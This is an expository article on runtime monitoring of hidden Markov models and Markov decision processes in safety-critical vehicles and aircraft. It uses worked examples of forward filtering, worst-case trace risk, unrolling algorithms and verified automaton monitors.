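# Runtime monitoring of Markov decision processes and neural predictors in safety-critical systems

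## What a runtime monitor does and how it estimates a hidden state

Runtime monitoring means checking a system while it operates. A runtime monitor is a program that reads observations of the running system and returns a verdict or a risk estimate. The trace is the sequence of observations it has received so far. Many computer scientists call the field runtime verification. Engineers use monitors on systems whose failures can kill people or wreck expensive machinery, such as cars, aircraft and spacecraft. A monitor for such a system rarely has all the information it needs. Sensors are noisy, other drivers and pilots make unpredictable choices, and neural networks, whose errors are hard to anticipate, now do much of the perception and prediction. Much of the research therefore concerns how to judge the danger a system is in from observations that do not reveal its state.

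### One execution instead of all of them

Engineers traditionally establish that a system is safe by verifying it before use. In model checking, the best-known automatic method, an engineer writes a mathematical model of the system and an algorithm examines every execution the model allows. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, contrast this with monitoring, which checks only whether the current execution meets the requirement. Monitoring is usually far easier, because the number of states a model checker has to cover multiplies with every component of the system, whereas a monitor usually stores only a little about the past. A monitor can also check a black box, meaning a system that nobody has a model of, as long as the relevant events are visible.

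A monitor checks only the execution it watches, so it is incomplete in the way that testing is. *Runtime Verification for Stochastic Systems* (Wilcox, 2010), an MIT master's thesis about monitoring cars, argues that monitoring is still useful because parts such as brakes wear out. A realistic model of a car over its lifetime includes random hardware failures, so no proof can show that the modeled car never fails, but a monitor can detect a failure when it happens.

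A runtime monitor reads only a trace while it runs, but building it can also require a model. When part of the system is hidden, someone has to use a model to work out what each sequence of observations implies, as Bollig (2026) makes clear in the lecture notes *Runtime Verification*.

### What a trace can settle

The simplest check is whether the trace has already broken a rule. Bauer and colleagues give the example of a rule that a bad event p must not happen before a program has called its set-up function, init. The rule is permanently broken if p comes first, permanently satisfied if init comes first, and undecided until one of them occurs. A monitor therefore returns one of three classical verdicts: violated if every continuation of the trace breaks the rule, satisfied if every continuation keeps it, and undecided otherwise. Bauer and colleagues argue that two verdicts would mislead,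 because an engineer needs to know whether a rule can no longer be broken or just hasn't been broken yet. Their method takes a rule in linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for statements about what happens before, after or until something else, and turns it into a finite automaton that returns each verdict as soon as the trace justifies it.

Many ordinary rules can receive only one of the two verdicts, violated or satisfied. A monitor can find that "the car never leaves the road" has been violated, but it cannot find the rule satisfied while the car is still driving. Other rules can receive neither verdict. For example, no finite trace settles "every request eventually gets an answer", because an unanswered request may still get its answer and a future request may wait forever. *Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems* (Fischer, 2025) cites a count by Bauer and colleagues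 in which 43 of 97 formulas from a standard collection of software requirements never got a definite verdict on any trace.

Some properties can be monitored on some traces but not on others. *Time for Timed Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes strongly monitorable properties, where every trace has some continuation that brings a final verdict, from weakly monitorable ones, where at least one trace does. One of Bollig's exercises gives a property that is weakly but not strongly monitorable: "p holds at the next step, or p holds infinitely often". If p holds at the next step, the property is satisfied, but otherwise the verdict depends on whether p holds infinitely often, which no later observation can settle.

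One remedy is to add a deadline. The rule "every request gets an answer within two seconds" is violated as soon as two seconds pass without an answer. Wilcox prefers this for safety work because a monitor that guesses about open-ended rules may reject executions that have not broken them. Fischer keeps the open-ended rule and bases the verdict on an estimate of the system. Suppose the system moves at random between finitely many visible states, and every possible move has at least some known minimum probability. The monitor can then construct the random process most likely to have produced the trace. Fischer proves that this process satisfies the rule with probability either 0 or 1, so the monitor can give a verdict at every step. It also attaches a confidence score, which grows without bound as the trace lengthens. The verdict may be wrong early on but is eventually right, which is of limited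 use to a car that has to brake now.

In physical systems the deadlines apply to measured quantities. Bauer and colleagues, whose timed logic deals in discrete events, point to work by Maler and Nickovic in 2004 for the different task of monitoring continuous signals. That work introduced signal temporal logic (STL), a language for timed requirements such as "stay at least 5 metres from the car ahead for the next 10 seconds". STL also comes with a number, the robustness, which measures by how much a signal satisfies a requirement (positive) or violates it (negative). For the bare condition "distance at least 5" the robustness is the distance minus 5. "Always during the next 10 seconds" takes the smallest value in that window and "at some time during the next 10 seconds" takes the largest. "And" takes the smaller of two values, "or" the larger, and "not" flips the sign. With d(u) for the distance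 at time u, the requirement above has the robustness

ρ(t) = min { d(u) − 5 : t ≤ u ≤ t + 10 }.

If the gap is 6.5 metres at its narrowest, the robustness is 1.5; if it dips to 4 metres, the robustness is −1. The verdict "satisfied" alone would not show how close the car came to violating the requirement. A robustness of 1.5 also means that the requirement still holds if every distance reading was off by less than 1.5 metres. The three verdicts apply here as well. If the gap is 4 metres after three seconds, the monitor can report "violated" immediately, but it can report "satisfied" only after all ten seconds, unless it has a forecast of the rest of the signal.

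Some requirements concern how often something happens, so no single event can settle whether they are met. *Statistical Runtime Checking of Probabilistic Properties*, by Sammapun, Lee and Sokolsky, gives the example of a soft real-time system, which may miss some of its deadlines but not too many. Here the monitor checks a property of the process's own probabilities. As Wilcox describes the method, the monitor divides the trace into sections and counts those that contain a missed deadline. If five sections in a hundred do, the estimate is 5 per cent, which the monitor compares with the limit. The estimate is unreliable until the trace is long, so Wilcox objects that the monitor will fail to detect a violation early in the system's life.

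The most important property for preventing accidents is the probability that a violation will happen soon. A monitor cannot compute this probability from the trace alone, so it also needs a model of how the system's state changes over time.

### Markov models and hidden states

A Markov chain is a model that moves between states at random, with probabilities that depend only on the present state. *Learning Verified Monitors for Hidden Markov Models* (van der Maas and Junges, 2025) uses a deliberately crude example, a car on a winter road. The car is either on a dry stretch, on an icy stretch or off the road. From a dry stretch, it moves to an icy stretch with probability 9/10 and leaves the road with probability 1/10. From an icy stretch, it moves to another icy stretch with probability 1/4, leaves the road with probability 1/4 and moves to a dry stretch with probability 1/2. Once the car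 leaves the road, it stays off.

A hidden Markov model (HMM) is a Markov chain whose states the monitor can infer only from observations, which may be ambiguous or noisy. The car's sensor returns "dry" on a dry stretch and "icy" both on a slippery road and in the state the monitor is meant to detect, so its reading doesn't distinguish those two.

The three verdicts are uninformative here because, for the rule that the car never leaves the road, the monitor can only return "undecided". It can't return "satisfied" because the car may always slide off later, and it can't return "violated" because any number of consecutive "icy" readings could come from a car that is still on the road, driving on ice. Bollig calls a trace "ugly" if the verdict will stay "undecided" however the trace continues, and in this model every trace is ugly from the first reading. Bollig also gives examples where the only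 obstacle is what the observer can see. In one, a fault changes nothing visible, so no monitor could detect it. In another, the fault always becomes visible eventually, but there is no upper limit on the delay.

Probabilities give a usable answer where certainty is unavailable. The first ingredient is the state risk, a number attached to each state, usually the probability of a failure within a fixed number of steps. That number of steps is the horizon. With a horizon of zero, the state risk is 1 off the road and 0 elsewhere. With a horizon of one step it is 1 off the road, 1/4 on ice and 1/10 on a dry stretch. With two steps the figure for ice rises to 1/4 + 1/4 × 1/4 + 1/2 × 1/10, or about 0.36. (Van der Maas and Junges also use "horizon" for the greatest length of trace that a monitor must handle, which is a different quantity.) The second ingredient is the belief, a probability distribution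 over the states the system may be in, given the trace. The trace risk is the expected state risk under that belief:

R(trace) = Σ b(s) · r(s), summed over all states s,

where b(s) is the belief in state s and r(s) its state risk.

### Forward filtering on the icy road

Forward filtering is the standard way to keep the belief up to date. Each time an observation z arrives, the monitor pushes the old belief through the transition probabilities to predict where the system is now. It multiplies each predicted probability by the probability that the state in question would produce z. The results no longer add up to 1, so it divides them all by their sum. In symbols, with P(s, s′) for the probability of moving from s to s′ and O(z | s′) for the probability of observing z in s′,

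b′(s′) = O(z | s′) · Σ b(s) · P(s, s′) / N,

where the sum runs over the old states s and N is the number that makes the new belief add up to 1.

Suppose the trace is dry, icy, icy, and take the horizon as zero, so that the risk is simply the probability that the car has left the road. The car starts on a dry stretch. After the first "icy" the prediction is 9/10 for ice and 1/10 for off the road. Both states produce "icy" with certainty, so the observation rules nothing out and the trace risk is 1/10. The second "icy" does more:

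| State | Predicted probability | Probability of reading "icy" | Product | New belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 9/10 × 1/2 = 18/40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Icy | 9/10 × 1/4 = 9/40 | 1 | 9/40 | 9/22 |
| Off the road | 9/10 × 1/4 + 1/10 × 1 = 13/40 | 1 | 13/40 | 13/22 |

The products add up to 22/40, and dividing by that sum gives the last column. The trace risk is 13/22, or about 0.59.

The second "icy" reading raised the risk from 10 to 59 per cent. Half the cars on ice would have reached a dry stretch by now, and since this one has not, it is more likely to be off the road. A third "icy" reading would raise the risk to 61/70, about 0.87. A "dry" reading instead would reduce it to zero, because a car off the road never produces that reading. With a horizon of one step instead of zero, the risk of the original trace is 13/22 + 9/22 × 1/4, about 0.69.

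This sensor is ambiguous but not noisy, so every observation probability is 0 or 1. Noise would change only the multiplication step. If a dry stretch gave the reading "icy" one time in ten, the dry row of the table would keep a probability of 18/400 instead of dropping to 0, and the risk would be 65/119, or about 0.55.

Filtering is cheap. Junges, Torfah and Seshia (2021), in *Runtime Monitors for Markov Decision Processes*, show that the time for a whole trace grows only in proportion to its length, for a given model, and that the monitor stores one number per state. It can discard the old readings, since the belief holds everything in them that bears on the future. (If the monitor works with exact fractions, the fractions themselves get longer; rounding avoids this at the cost of a growing error.)

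The calculation is exact, but its result depends on the probabilities supplied to the monitor. If the true chance of sliding off an icy stretch were 1/8 instead of 1/4, and the chance of moving to dry road were 1/8 higher, the trace dry, icy, icy would have a risk of 17/35, or about 0.49. The monitor could not detect the error from those three readings.

### Alarms, and choices without probabilities

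The designer picks a threshold to turn a risk into an alarm. Van der Maas and Junges call a trace unsafe if its risk is above the threshold and safe if it is below. With a threshold of 1/4, the trace dry, icy is safe because its risk is 1/10, and dry, icy, icy is unsafe because its risk is 13/22. A missed alarm is silence on an unsafe trace, which would happen if the monitor waited for a third "icy". A false alarm is an alarm on a safe trace, which would happen if the monitor reacted to the first "icy". The definitions also allow two thresholds, and both an alarm and silence count as correct when the risk is between them.

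The terms "false alarm" and "missed alarm" describe traces, not what happened to the car. After dry, icy, icy, the car is still on the road in 9 of 22 cases, but an alarm in those cases does not count as false. One car in ten leaves the road right after the first dry stretch, when the monitor raises no alarm, and this does not count as a missed alarm. Accidents can therefore happen without warning even when a monitor has no missed alarms in this sense. How the system responds to an alarm is a separate design question. *Runtime Monitoring under Uncertainty in Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (Torfah, 2025) includes the recovery action, or fallback, in the definition of monitoring.

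A Markov decision process (MDP) is a Markov chain with added choices whose probabilities are unknown or left open. Suppose the driver may brake on ice, but we don't know how often, and braking raises the chance of leaving the road from 1/4 to 1/2 and lowers the chance of reaching a dry stretch from 1/2 to 1/4. A policy is a rule that settles every such choice, such as "always brake on ice", and once the policy is fixed the MDP becomes an ordinary Markov chain. Under "never brake", the trace dry, icy, icy still has a risk of 13/22. Under "always brake", the same calculation gives 22/31, about 0.71. Junges and colleagues define the trace risk in an MDP as the largest value that any policy can produce, so here it is 22/31. This definition is deliberately cautious because it treats the driver as an adversary. It also requires a filtering monitor to track a set of beliefs instead of a single one.

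### How state estimation came into runtime verification

The filtering algorithm is older than its use in monitors. Until about 2010, work on runtime verification mostly assumed that the properties to be checked were visible. Wilcox argued that this assumption fails for a car or a space probe, where sensing every variable reliably is too expensive. Wilcox's thesis uses the example of SAFELANE, a module that detects unintended lane departures and can steer the car back, so it needs its own safety check. In *Runtime Verification of Stochastic, Faulty Systems*, Wilcox and Williams (2010) describe the system's hardware and software by a probabilistic automaton and the safety requirement by a second automaton. They then filter over pairs of states, one from each automaton, because the requirement's state depends on which states the system passed through, and separate estimates would ignore that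 connection. Wilcox tested the method only on a model of one actuator component, so the evidence for it was modest.

A year later, *Runtime Verification with State Estimation*, by Stoller, Bartocci and colleagues, used a similar calculation to handle a different kind of missing information, events that the monitor itself had skipped to save computing time. The paper tested the method on a software model of a Mars rover, in which a success report must follow every command, with no failure report in between. In the paper's illustrative HMM, a command that has reached its instrument then produces a result with probability 0.93, and the result is a success with probability 0.97. If the one event after the dispatch is missing from the trace, the probability that it was the success is 0.93 × 0.97, or about 0.90. The algorithm fills each gap in this way, averaging over the possible lengths when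 a gap's length is unknown. On traces with simulated gaps, it was much more accurate than a check that ignored them. *A New Syntax and Semantics for Probabilistic Trace Expressions* (2026) lists the paper among the oldest on partial observability in runtime verification.

Skipping events saved less than it first appeared to. *Monitoring with uncertainty* (2013), from the same line of work, reports that filling the gaps often took over ten times as much computation as monitoring the events themselves, because it required repeated matrix multiplications. Bartocci, Grosu and colleagues nevertheless extended *Runtime Verification with State Estimation* to predict violations, as later monitors also do. Their model estimates how likely each monitored object is to violate its requirement in the near future, and the system gives more of its limited monitoring time to the objects at greatest risk.

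## An aircraft landing while a vehicle may cross the runway

An autonomous aircraft is on its final approach, and a ground vehicle beside the runway may be about to cross. A perception module estimates the vehicle's position, sometimes wrongly. The aircraft can land, or it can go around, which means breaking off the approach, climbing and trying again. A runtime monitor has to estimate the collision risk while there is still time to go around. Torfah traces the example to a problem Boeing posed in Assured Autonomy, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. Junges, Torfah and Seshia work through a small version of it in *Runtime Monitoring for Markov Decision Processes* (2021), the preprint of the paper in which they define the trace risk of an MDP.

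### The world model and the perception model

Each state of the world model combines the vehicle's position (left, middle or right) with the plane's distance (D2, D1 or D0, with D0 the closest). The state to avoid has the vehicle in the middle and the plane at D0. At each step, the model leaves open whether the plane moves closer and whether the vehicle receives a signal to wait. The vehicle then moves or stays at random.

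The perception model gives the probability of each report in each state. If the vehicle is on the right, the module reports "right" with probability 1/2 when the plane is at D2, 2/3 at D1 and 19/20 at D0. If the vehicle is in the middle, the module reports "middle" with probability 3/4 at D1 and 49/50 at D0. The reports are most reliable when the least time remains to go around, so the monitor cannot rely on waiting for a more reliable report.

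Why not put a probability on the signal as well? Češka, Junges and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Computation of Conditional Probabilities in MDPs and Markov Chain Families*, give three reasons for leaving choices open in a model. Some behaviour does not follow a probability distribution, some probabilities are unknown, and modellers sometimes merge states to keep a model small, which loses the exact probabilities. On the runway, engineers can measure the perception module's error rates by testing it on images where they know the vehicle's position. They have no comparable test for how often a controller will tell a vehicle to wait. (Where simulation data are available, a monitor can use learned probabilities, as in *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* by Skurka, van der Maas and colleagues (2026).)

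Once a policy has settled the choices, forward filtering works here as it did on the icy road. Suppose that the vehicle started on the right and received no signal, and that the plane has moved from D2 to D1. The vehicle is now equally likely to be on the right or in the middle. The module then reports "middle", which it does with probability 1/3 if the vehicle is on the right and 3/4 if it is in the middle. The belief that the vehicle is on the right becomes

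(1/2 · 1/3) / (1/2 · 1/3 + 1/2 · 3/4) = (4/24) / (13/24) = 4/13,

and the belief that it is in the middle becomes 9/13. The report has raised the probability of a vehicle in the middle from 50 to about 69 per cent.

This update assumes that errors in successive reports are independent given the true state. But a neural network that mistakes a shadow for a vehicle may well make the same mistake on the next image. Two reports of "middle" would then contain little more information than one, but the monitor would treat them as independent evidence. A modeller can represent persistent errors by adding states such as "shadow present", but this makes the model larger.

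### Why the trace risk is a maximum

The open choice affects the expected risk. Suppose for simplicity that a vehicle always obeys the signal to wait. If it received the signal, it is still on the right, and the report of "middle" was an error. Suppose also that, with the plane at D1, the state risk is 1/10 for a vehicle on the right and 1/2 for a vehicle in the middle. The expected risk after the report is then 4/13 · 1/10 + 9/13 · 1/2, or about 0.38, without the signal and 0.1 with it.

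The monitor does not know which of the two applies, so the trace risk, being the largest value over all policies, is 0.38. In symbols,

R(τ) = max over σ of Σ Pr_σ(π | τ) · r(last(π)),

where τ is the trace, σ ranges over the policies under which the trace can occur, and the sum runs over all state sequences π of the same length as the trace, each ending in a state last(π) with state risk r(last(π)).

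A designer might instead assume that the vehicle receives the signal half the time. Before the report, the vehicle would then be on the right with probability 3/4 and in the middle with probability 1/4. After the report, the probabilities would be 4/7 and 3/7, and the risk would be about 0.27, so a monitor with a threshold of 0.3 would let the plane land. But if controllers at this airport never send the signal, the correct risk is 0.38 and the monitor has missed an alarm. Using the maximum risk prevents this kind of mistake, because when the maximum is below the threshold, the risk is below it whatever choices are made.

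This caution causes false alarms. At an airport where vehicles always receive the signal, the monitor would order a go-around when the actual risk was 0.1. Needless go-arounds burn fuel and put the aircraft back into traffic, so an overcautious monitor can also be dangerous.

The definition is also cautious because it lets a policy base its choices on the entire sequence of true states. Real controllers lack this information, so they must act the same way in situations they cannot tell apart. Češka and colleagues also study policies that must make the same choice throughout a group of states. Deciding whether any such policy pushes the risk over a threshold is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm for it is known. Letting policies use the full sequence of true states is less realistic but makes the computation much easier.

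### From one belief to a set of beliefs

The obvious way to extend filtering to an MDP is to keep a belief for every policy. After each observation, the monitor updates each belief once for every way the next choices could be made. With two options per step, 20 observations produce more than a million beliefs. The number can grow even faster because a policy may choose differently in each state the system could be in.

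Many of these beliefs are redundant. A belief is a list of probabilities, so it corresponds to a point in a space with one dimension fewer than there are states. The convex hull of these points is the smallest shape without dents that contains them all. The expected risk is a weighted sum of the probabilities in a belief, so it always reaches its largest value over the hull at a corner. The monitor can therefore discard every belief that isn't a corner of the hull.

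Discarding them is also safe for later steps, because updating a mixture of two beliefs gives a mixture of the two updated beliefs. For the vehicle that receives the signal half the time, the belief after the report is 4/7 on the right and 3/7 in the middle. This is a mixture of the belief without the signal (4/13 and 9/13), with weight 13/21, and the belief with it (1 and 0), with weight 8/21. The weights were equal before the report, but they shifted to the ratio 13 to 8 because a report of "middle" has probability 13/24 without the signal and 8/24 with it.

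The number of corners can also grow exponentially. Junges and colleagues prove that there are MDPs with only 2n + 1 states for which the hull has 2^n corners. In one such MDP, the system moves from a start state to the first state of one of n pairs, each with probability 1/n. The policy then either leaves it there or moves it to the second state of the pair, and all the states look the same to the sensor. Since the policy can choose separately for every pair, there are 2^n possible beliefs, each with probability 1/n on one state of every pair. Each belief is a corner because, if the state risk is 1 on the states it includes and 0 elsewhere, no other belief has as high an expected risk. With n = 20, the model has 41 states and the monitor has to store 1,048,576 beliefs.

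Junges and colleagues show that if a monitor takes the shortcut of dropping states whose probability has become very small, the resulting error has no general bound. Suppose the belief in a dangerous state is 0.001 and the monitor rounds it down to zero. It then receives an observation that the dangerous state always produces, but the remaining, safe states produce only once in a million times. The correct belief in the dangerous state is now about 0.999, but the monitor still has it at zero, and no later observation can raise it. A smaller cut-off does not solve the problem, since a rarer observation would have the same effect.

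In the model with n pairs, however, n comparisons are enough to find the trace risk, because the worst policy picks the state with the higher risk in each pair. Filtering needs 2^n beliefs because it has to cover every possible continuation of the trace. An algorithm that computes only the largest risk on the trace so far can avoid tracking all of these beliefs.

### Unrolling the model over the trace

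The second algorithm of Junges and colleagues takes the whole trace and turns the trace risk into the probability of reaching a goal state, which model checkers routinely compute.

The algorithm first unrolls the MDP by making a separate copy of each state for each time step. Every transition leads from a copy at one time step to a copy at the next, so the unrolled MDP has no loops. Its size is at most the number of states multiplied by the length of the trace. In practice it is usually far smaller, because the observations rule out most states at each step.

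Next, the algorithm adds the risk as a final transition. From each state s at the end of the trace, the system moves to a goal state, "failure", with probability r(s), and otherwise to a second end state, "no failure". If the state risks are not probabilities but other values, such as costs, the algorithm first divides them by the largest one, then multiplies the final result by that same value.

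The algorithm accounts for the observations by changing the transitions. Whenever a state could have produced an observation other than the one in the trace, the algorithm redirects the probability of those other observations to the initial state. For example, a vehicle in the middle at D1 produces the report "middle" with probability 3/4, so the other 1/4 goes back to the initial state. Češka and colleagues call this the restart method and credit it to 2014 work by Baier and colleagues.

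Finally, a model checker computes the largest probability, over all policies, of reaching "failure". Restarting works like rejection sampling, a technique in which one repeats a random experiment and throws away every run that doesn't match the data. The runs that remain have exactly the probabilities that the trace implies. In the landing example without the signal, let x be the probability of eventually reaching "failure". A single attempt matches the report and ends in "failure" with probability 1/2 · 1/3 · 1/10 + 1/2 · 3/4 · 1/2 = 49/240. It contradicts the report with probability 11/24, and then everything begins again. So

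x = 49/240 + 11/24 · x,

which gives x = 49/130, the same 0.38 as before. With the signal, the equation is x = 1/30 + 2/3 · x, and x is 0.1. The model checker returns the larger value. The restarts give the adversary no extra power, because some policy that depends only on the present state always achieves the largest probability of reaching a goal, and such a policy makes the same choices in every attempt.

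A model checker can solve this problem by linear programming in time polynomial in the size of the model and the length of the trace, without computing the exponentially large set of beliefs. But unlike a filtering monitor, an unrolling monitor has to store the whole trace and solve a new, longer problem after each observation.

### How the two algorithms performed

Junges and colleagues tested their algorithms on larger versions of the landing problem and on two families of robot problems. In "refuel", a robot must not run out of energy between charging stations, and in "evade", a robot must not collide with another robot. For each model, they generated 50 random traces of up to 500 observations. An algorithm succeeded on a trace if it processed each observation within one second. The table gives the share of traces on which each algorithm succeeded. Torfah presented these figures for filtering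 without the hull reduction and for unrolling.

| Model | States | Filtering, 100 steps | Unrolling, 100 steps | Filtering, 500 steps | Unrolling, 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airport A | 20,232 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Airport C | 41,820 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 22% |
| Refuel A | 45,073 | 2% | 100% | 2% | 100% |
| Refuel B | 90,154 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 92% |
| Evade I | 377,101 | 26% | 98% | 4% | 90% |
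| Evade V A | 1,001 | 26% | 100% | 26% | 100% |

Plain filtering failed on every airport trace, even the short ones. It also failed on about three quarters of the traces for Evade V A, even though that model has only 1,001 states. Unrolling worked on the largest model, Evade I, because few states were consistent with the observations at each step. The unrolled MDP for a 100-step trace averaged 332 states, or about three per step.

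The hull reduction makes filtering faster in practice, although Junges and colleagues stress that it does not prevent the exponential growth in memory. Filtering with the reduction outperforms unrolling when only a few corners remain after each update, for instance when open choices are rare or when the next observation reveals what the policy chose. The work per observation then stays roughly constant as the trace gets longer, while the unrolled MDP keeps growing. A designer can check this in advance by simulating traces from the model and counting the corners.

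Unrolling did poorly on Airport C with 500 observations, where it kept up on only 11 of the 50 traces. The restart transitions probably contributed, since they put loops into a model that had none. Size alone does not explain the result, because the unrolled MDPs averaged 2,097 states there and 2,171 for Refuel B, where unrolling succeeded on 46 traces.

Value iteration, the standard fast method for solving MDPs, handles loops back to the start poorly. It begins with a rough estimate for each state and repeatedly recalculates each estimate from those of the states that can come next, until the numbers stop changing much. Suppose that each observation in a trace of 100 had probability 1/2. A single attempt would then reproduce the whole trace with probability about 10^-30, and nearly all the probability would return to the start. Each round of value iteration would change the estimates only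 slightly, so the program would either run for an extremely long time or stop before the estimates were accurate.

### A faster method without restarts

Češka and colleagues remove the restarts by asking a different question. Write G for the goal, here a failure, and E for the evidence, here the event that the system produces the observed trace. For a fixed policy, the risk is Pr(G and E) divided by Pr(E). One might hope to maximise the top and the bottom of this fraction separately, since each is an ordinary reachability problem, but two policies are enough to show that this goes wrong:

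| Policy | Pr(G and E) | Pr(E) | Risk given the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |

The largest numerator is 0.3 and the largest denominator is 0.6, so dividing them gives 0.5. The true trace risk is 1, because under policy B the trace occurs only when a failure follows. Dividing the maxima can underestimate the risk but never overestimate it, because the policy with the largest numerator has a denominator no larger than the maximum, so its own risk is at least as high as the quotient.

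The case also shows how severe the worst-case definition can be. The observed trace is six times less likely under policy B than under policy A, but this does not affect the result. An observer who considered the two policies equally likely beforehand would calculate a risk of 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57. The maximum is right for someone with no grounds for weighing one policy against the other, but an engineer who has such grounds should build them into the model as probabilities.

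Instead of computing the fraction, Češka and colleagues compare it with a candidate value λ. For any policy under which the trace can occur, the risk exceeds λ exactly when Pr(G and E) − λ · Pr(E) is greater than 0. The trace risk therefore exceeds λ exactly when

max over σ of [ Pr_σ(G and E) − λ · Pr_σ(E) ] > 0.

With λ = 0.5, policy A scores 0.3 − 0.5 · 0.6 = 0 and policy B scores 0.1 − 0.5 · 0.1 = 0.05, so the risk is above 0.5. With λ = 0.9, A scores −0.24 but B still scores 0.01. At λ = 1 the best score is 0, so the risk is 1.

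This score contains no division, and a program can compute it as an expected reward on the unrolled MDP. A path that matches the trace and ends in state s receives r(s) − λ, and a path that contradicts the trace stops and receives nothing. For the landing without the signal and λ = 0.3, the vehicle on the right contributes 1/6 · (0.1 − 0.3) and the vehicle in the middle contributes 3/8 · (0.5 − 0.3). The sum is about 0.04, which is positive, so the risk is above 0.3 and the plane should go around. With λ = 0.4, the sum is about −0.01 and the policy with the signal has a score of −0.1. Both are negative, so the trace risk is not above 0.4.

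Because contradicting paths stop instead of restarting, the unrolled MDP remains loop-free. The program can work backwards from the last time step, choosing the best option in each state once, in time proportional to the size of the unrolled MDP. Before calculating the maximum, the algorithm excludes policies under which the trace cannot occur. Such a policy would score 0 for every λ and could hide the fact that every relevant policy scores below 0.

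An alarm requires only one test, with λ set to the alarm threshold. To display the risk itself, the monitor can use bisection. It tests λ = 1/2, keeps the half of the range that contains the risk, and repeats with the midpoint of that half. Twenty tests determine the risk to within one millionth. Češka and colleagues also found a way to stop early. A fixed policy's score is linear in λ, so a policy that is best at both ends of the remaining range is best everywhere between them. The program then computes that policy's fraction directly.

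To measure the effect on monitoring, Češka and colleagues reran models from the 2021 experiments on ten traces of 250 observations each. They compared the 2021 program, the restart method built into the model checker Storm, and their new method, also in Storm. The average times to evaluate a trace, in seconds, were:

| Model | 2021 program | Restart method in Storm | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
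| airportB | 21.7 | 6.71 | 0.42 |
| evadeI | 1.37 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| evadeV | 17.6 | 6.62 | 0.86 |
| refuelA | 3.38 | 1.00 | 0.29 |

On airportB the new method is about 50 times faster than the 2021 program. Storm's preprocessing alone made the restart method three times faster, and removing the restarts made it another 16 times faster. For a monitor on a moving aircraft, the slowest trace matters more than the average. On evadeV the slowest trace took 54.1 seconds with the 2021 program, 24.8 seconds with the restart method in Storm, and 1.71 seconds with the new method.

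Češka and colleagues also checked the programs' results against exact arithmetic on 318 benchmark problems, counting a result as wrong if it was off by more than a thousandth of the correct value. With ordinary floating-point numbers, the restart method was wrong on 171 of them, often by far more than that threshold. The new method, with bisection and the early stop, made no errors. The benchmarks also included Bayesian networks and communication protocols, and the monitoring problems were deliberately hard, so 171 out of 318 does not estimate how often a restart-based monitor would be wrong in use. Such errors are dangerous in a monitor because value iteration that starts from zero and stops too early gives a risk that is too low, and the monitor then fails to raise an alarm when it should.

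Exact arithmetic, which uses fractions and never rounds, avoids these errors but is slower. With it, plain bisection ran out of time on 106 of the benchmarks and the restart method on 60. The early stop reduced bisection's timeouts to 9. A designer who can tolerate a known error may do better still by running each test in exact arithmetic and ending the bisection once the range is narrower than one millionth. This limits the number of tests and guarantees the result to within one millionth.

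## A small automaton proved correct on every trace

The monitors described so far calculate probabilities while the system runs. A filtering monitor updates one number per state at every reading, and an unrolling monitor solves an optimisation problem. A small embedded processor may lack the time or memory for either. The monitor is also safety-critical, so engineers have to validate it, which is hard if it contains a model checker.

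Designers can instead do the probability calculations at design time and install only a finite automaton, which is a table that gives the next state for each combination of current state and reading, with some states marked as alarm states. The monitor then handles each reading with one table lookup and no arithmetic. The designers still have to show that it raises its alarm on the right traces.

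### Two automata for the icy road

Van der Maas and Junges propose two automata, A and B, for the car on the winter road, whose sensor returns "icy" both on ice and off the road. The risk is the probability that the car has left the road, the alarm threshold is 0.25, and the traces have at most three readings. Automaton A raises its alarm whenever the last two readings were both "icy". On traces of three readings, automaton B wrongly stays silent after two "icy" readings and wrongly raises its alarm if the last reading is "dry".

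The car starts on a dry stretch and never moves from one dry stretch straight to another, so the model can produce only four traces of this length or shorter:

| Trace | Risk | Correct response | Automaton A |
|---|---|---|---|
| dry | 0 | silence | silence |
| dry, icy | 1/10 | silence | silence |
| dry, icy, dry | 0 | silence | silence |
| dry, icy, icy | 13/22 | alarm | alarm |

Automaton A is correct on all four traces. Automaton B is wrong on the trace dry, icy, icy because it raises no alarm although the car has probably left the road.

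Automaton A is correct on traces of any length. A "dry" reading shows exactly where the car is, so the risk depends only on how many "icy" readings have come since the last "dry" one. The risk rises from 1/10 to 13/22 to 61/70 and keeps rising with each further "icy" reading. Few realistic models allow such a short argument, so a general method has to search the traces.

### What makes a monitor correct

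The definition uses two risk thresholds, λ_s for safe traces and λ_u for unsafe ones, with λ_s ≤ λ_u, and a horizon h, here the maximum number of readings in a trace. A monitor is correct if, for every trace of at most h readings that the HMM can produce, it raises an alarm when the risk is above λ_u and does not raise one when the risk is below λ_s.

A correct automaton always exists, because there are finitely many traces up to the horizon and an automaton could in the worst case have a separate path for each. Finding a small one is difficult, but a gap between the thresholds helps. With λ_s = 0.05 and λ_u = 0.25, the trace "dry, icy" falls into the gap, where either response is acceptable. An automaton that raises its alarm at every "icy" reading is then also correct, and it needs two states instead of automaton A's three.

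Correctness here is relative to a known HMM. If the true chance of leaving the road from a dry stretch were 3/10 instead of 1/10, the trace dry, icy would have a risk of 3/10. Automaton A would miss that alarm even though its correctness proof contained no mistake. The model also needs a probability for every move, so an engineer applying the method to the landing aircraft must first estimate how often controllers signal vehicles to wait.

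The guarantee also holds only up to the horizon, so an automaton proved correct for ten readings may be wrong at the eleventh. Resetting it after every ten readings would not extend the proof, because the proof assumes that the system begins in the HMM's initial state.

### Whether an accurate monitor exists at all

Sistla and co-authors had earlier studied a different property of hidden Markov systems, which they called monitorability. Their monitor classifies a whole run, which may continue forever, as faulty or sound. It can err by raising no alarm on a faulty run or by raising one on a sound run. A system is monitorable if, for every ε above zero, some monitor keeps the probability of each error below ε.

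Some systems fail this test because the evidence stops accumulating. Suppose a warning light comes on at the first press of the brake pedal with probability 0.9 in a faulty car and 0.2 in a sound one, after which the two cars behave identically. No later observation helps, so the error cannot fall below a fixed level. If the light came on with these probabilities at every press, independently of earlier presses, the proportion of presses that turned it on would soon be enough to identify the faulty car.

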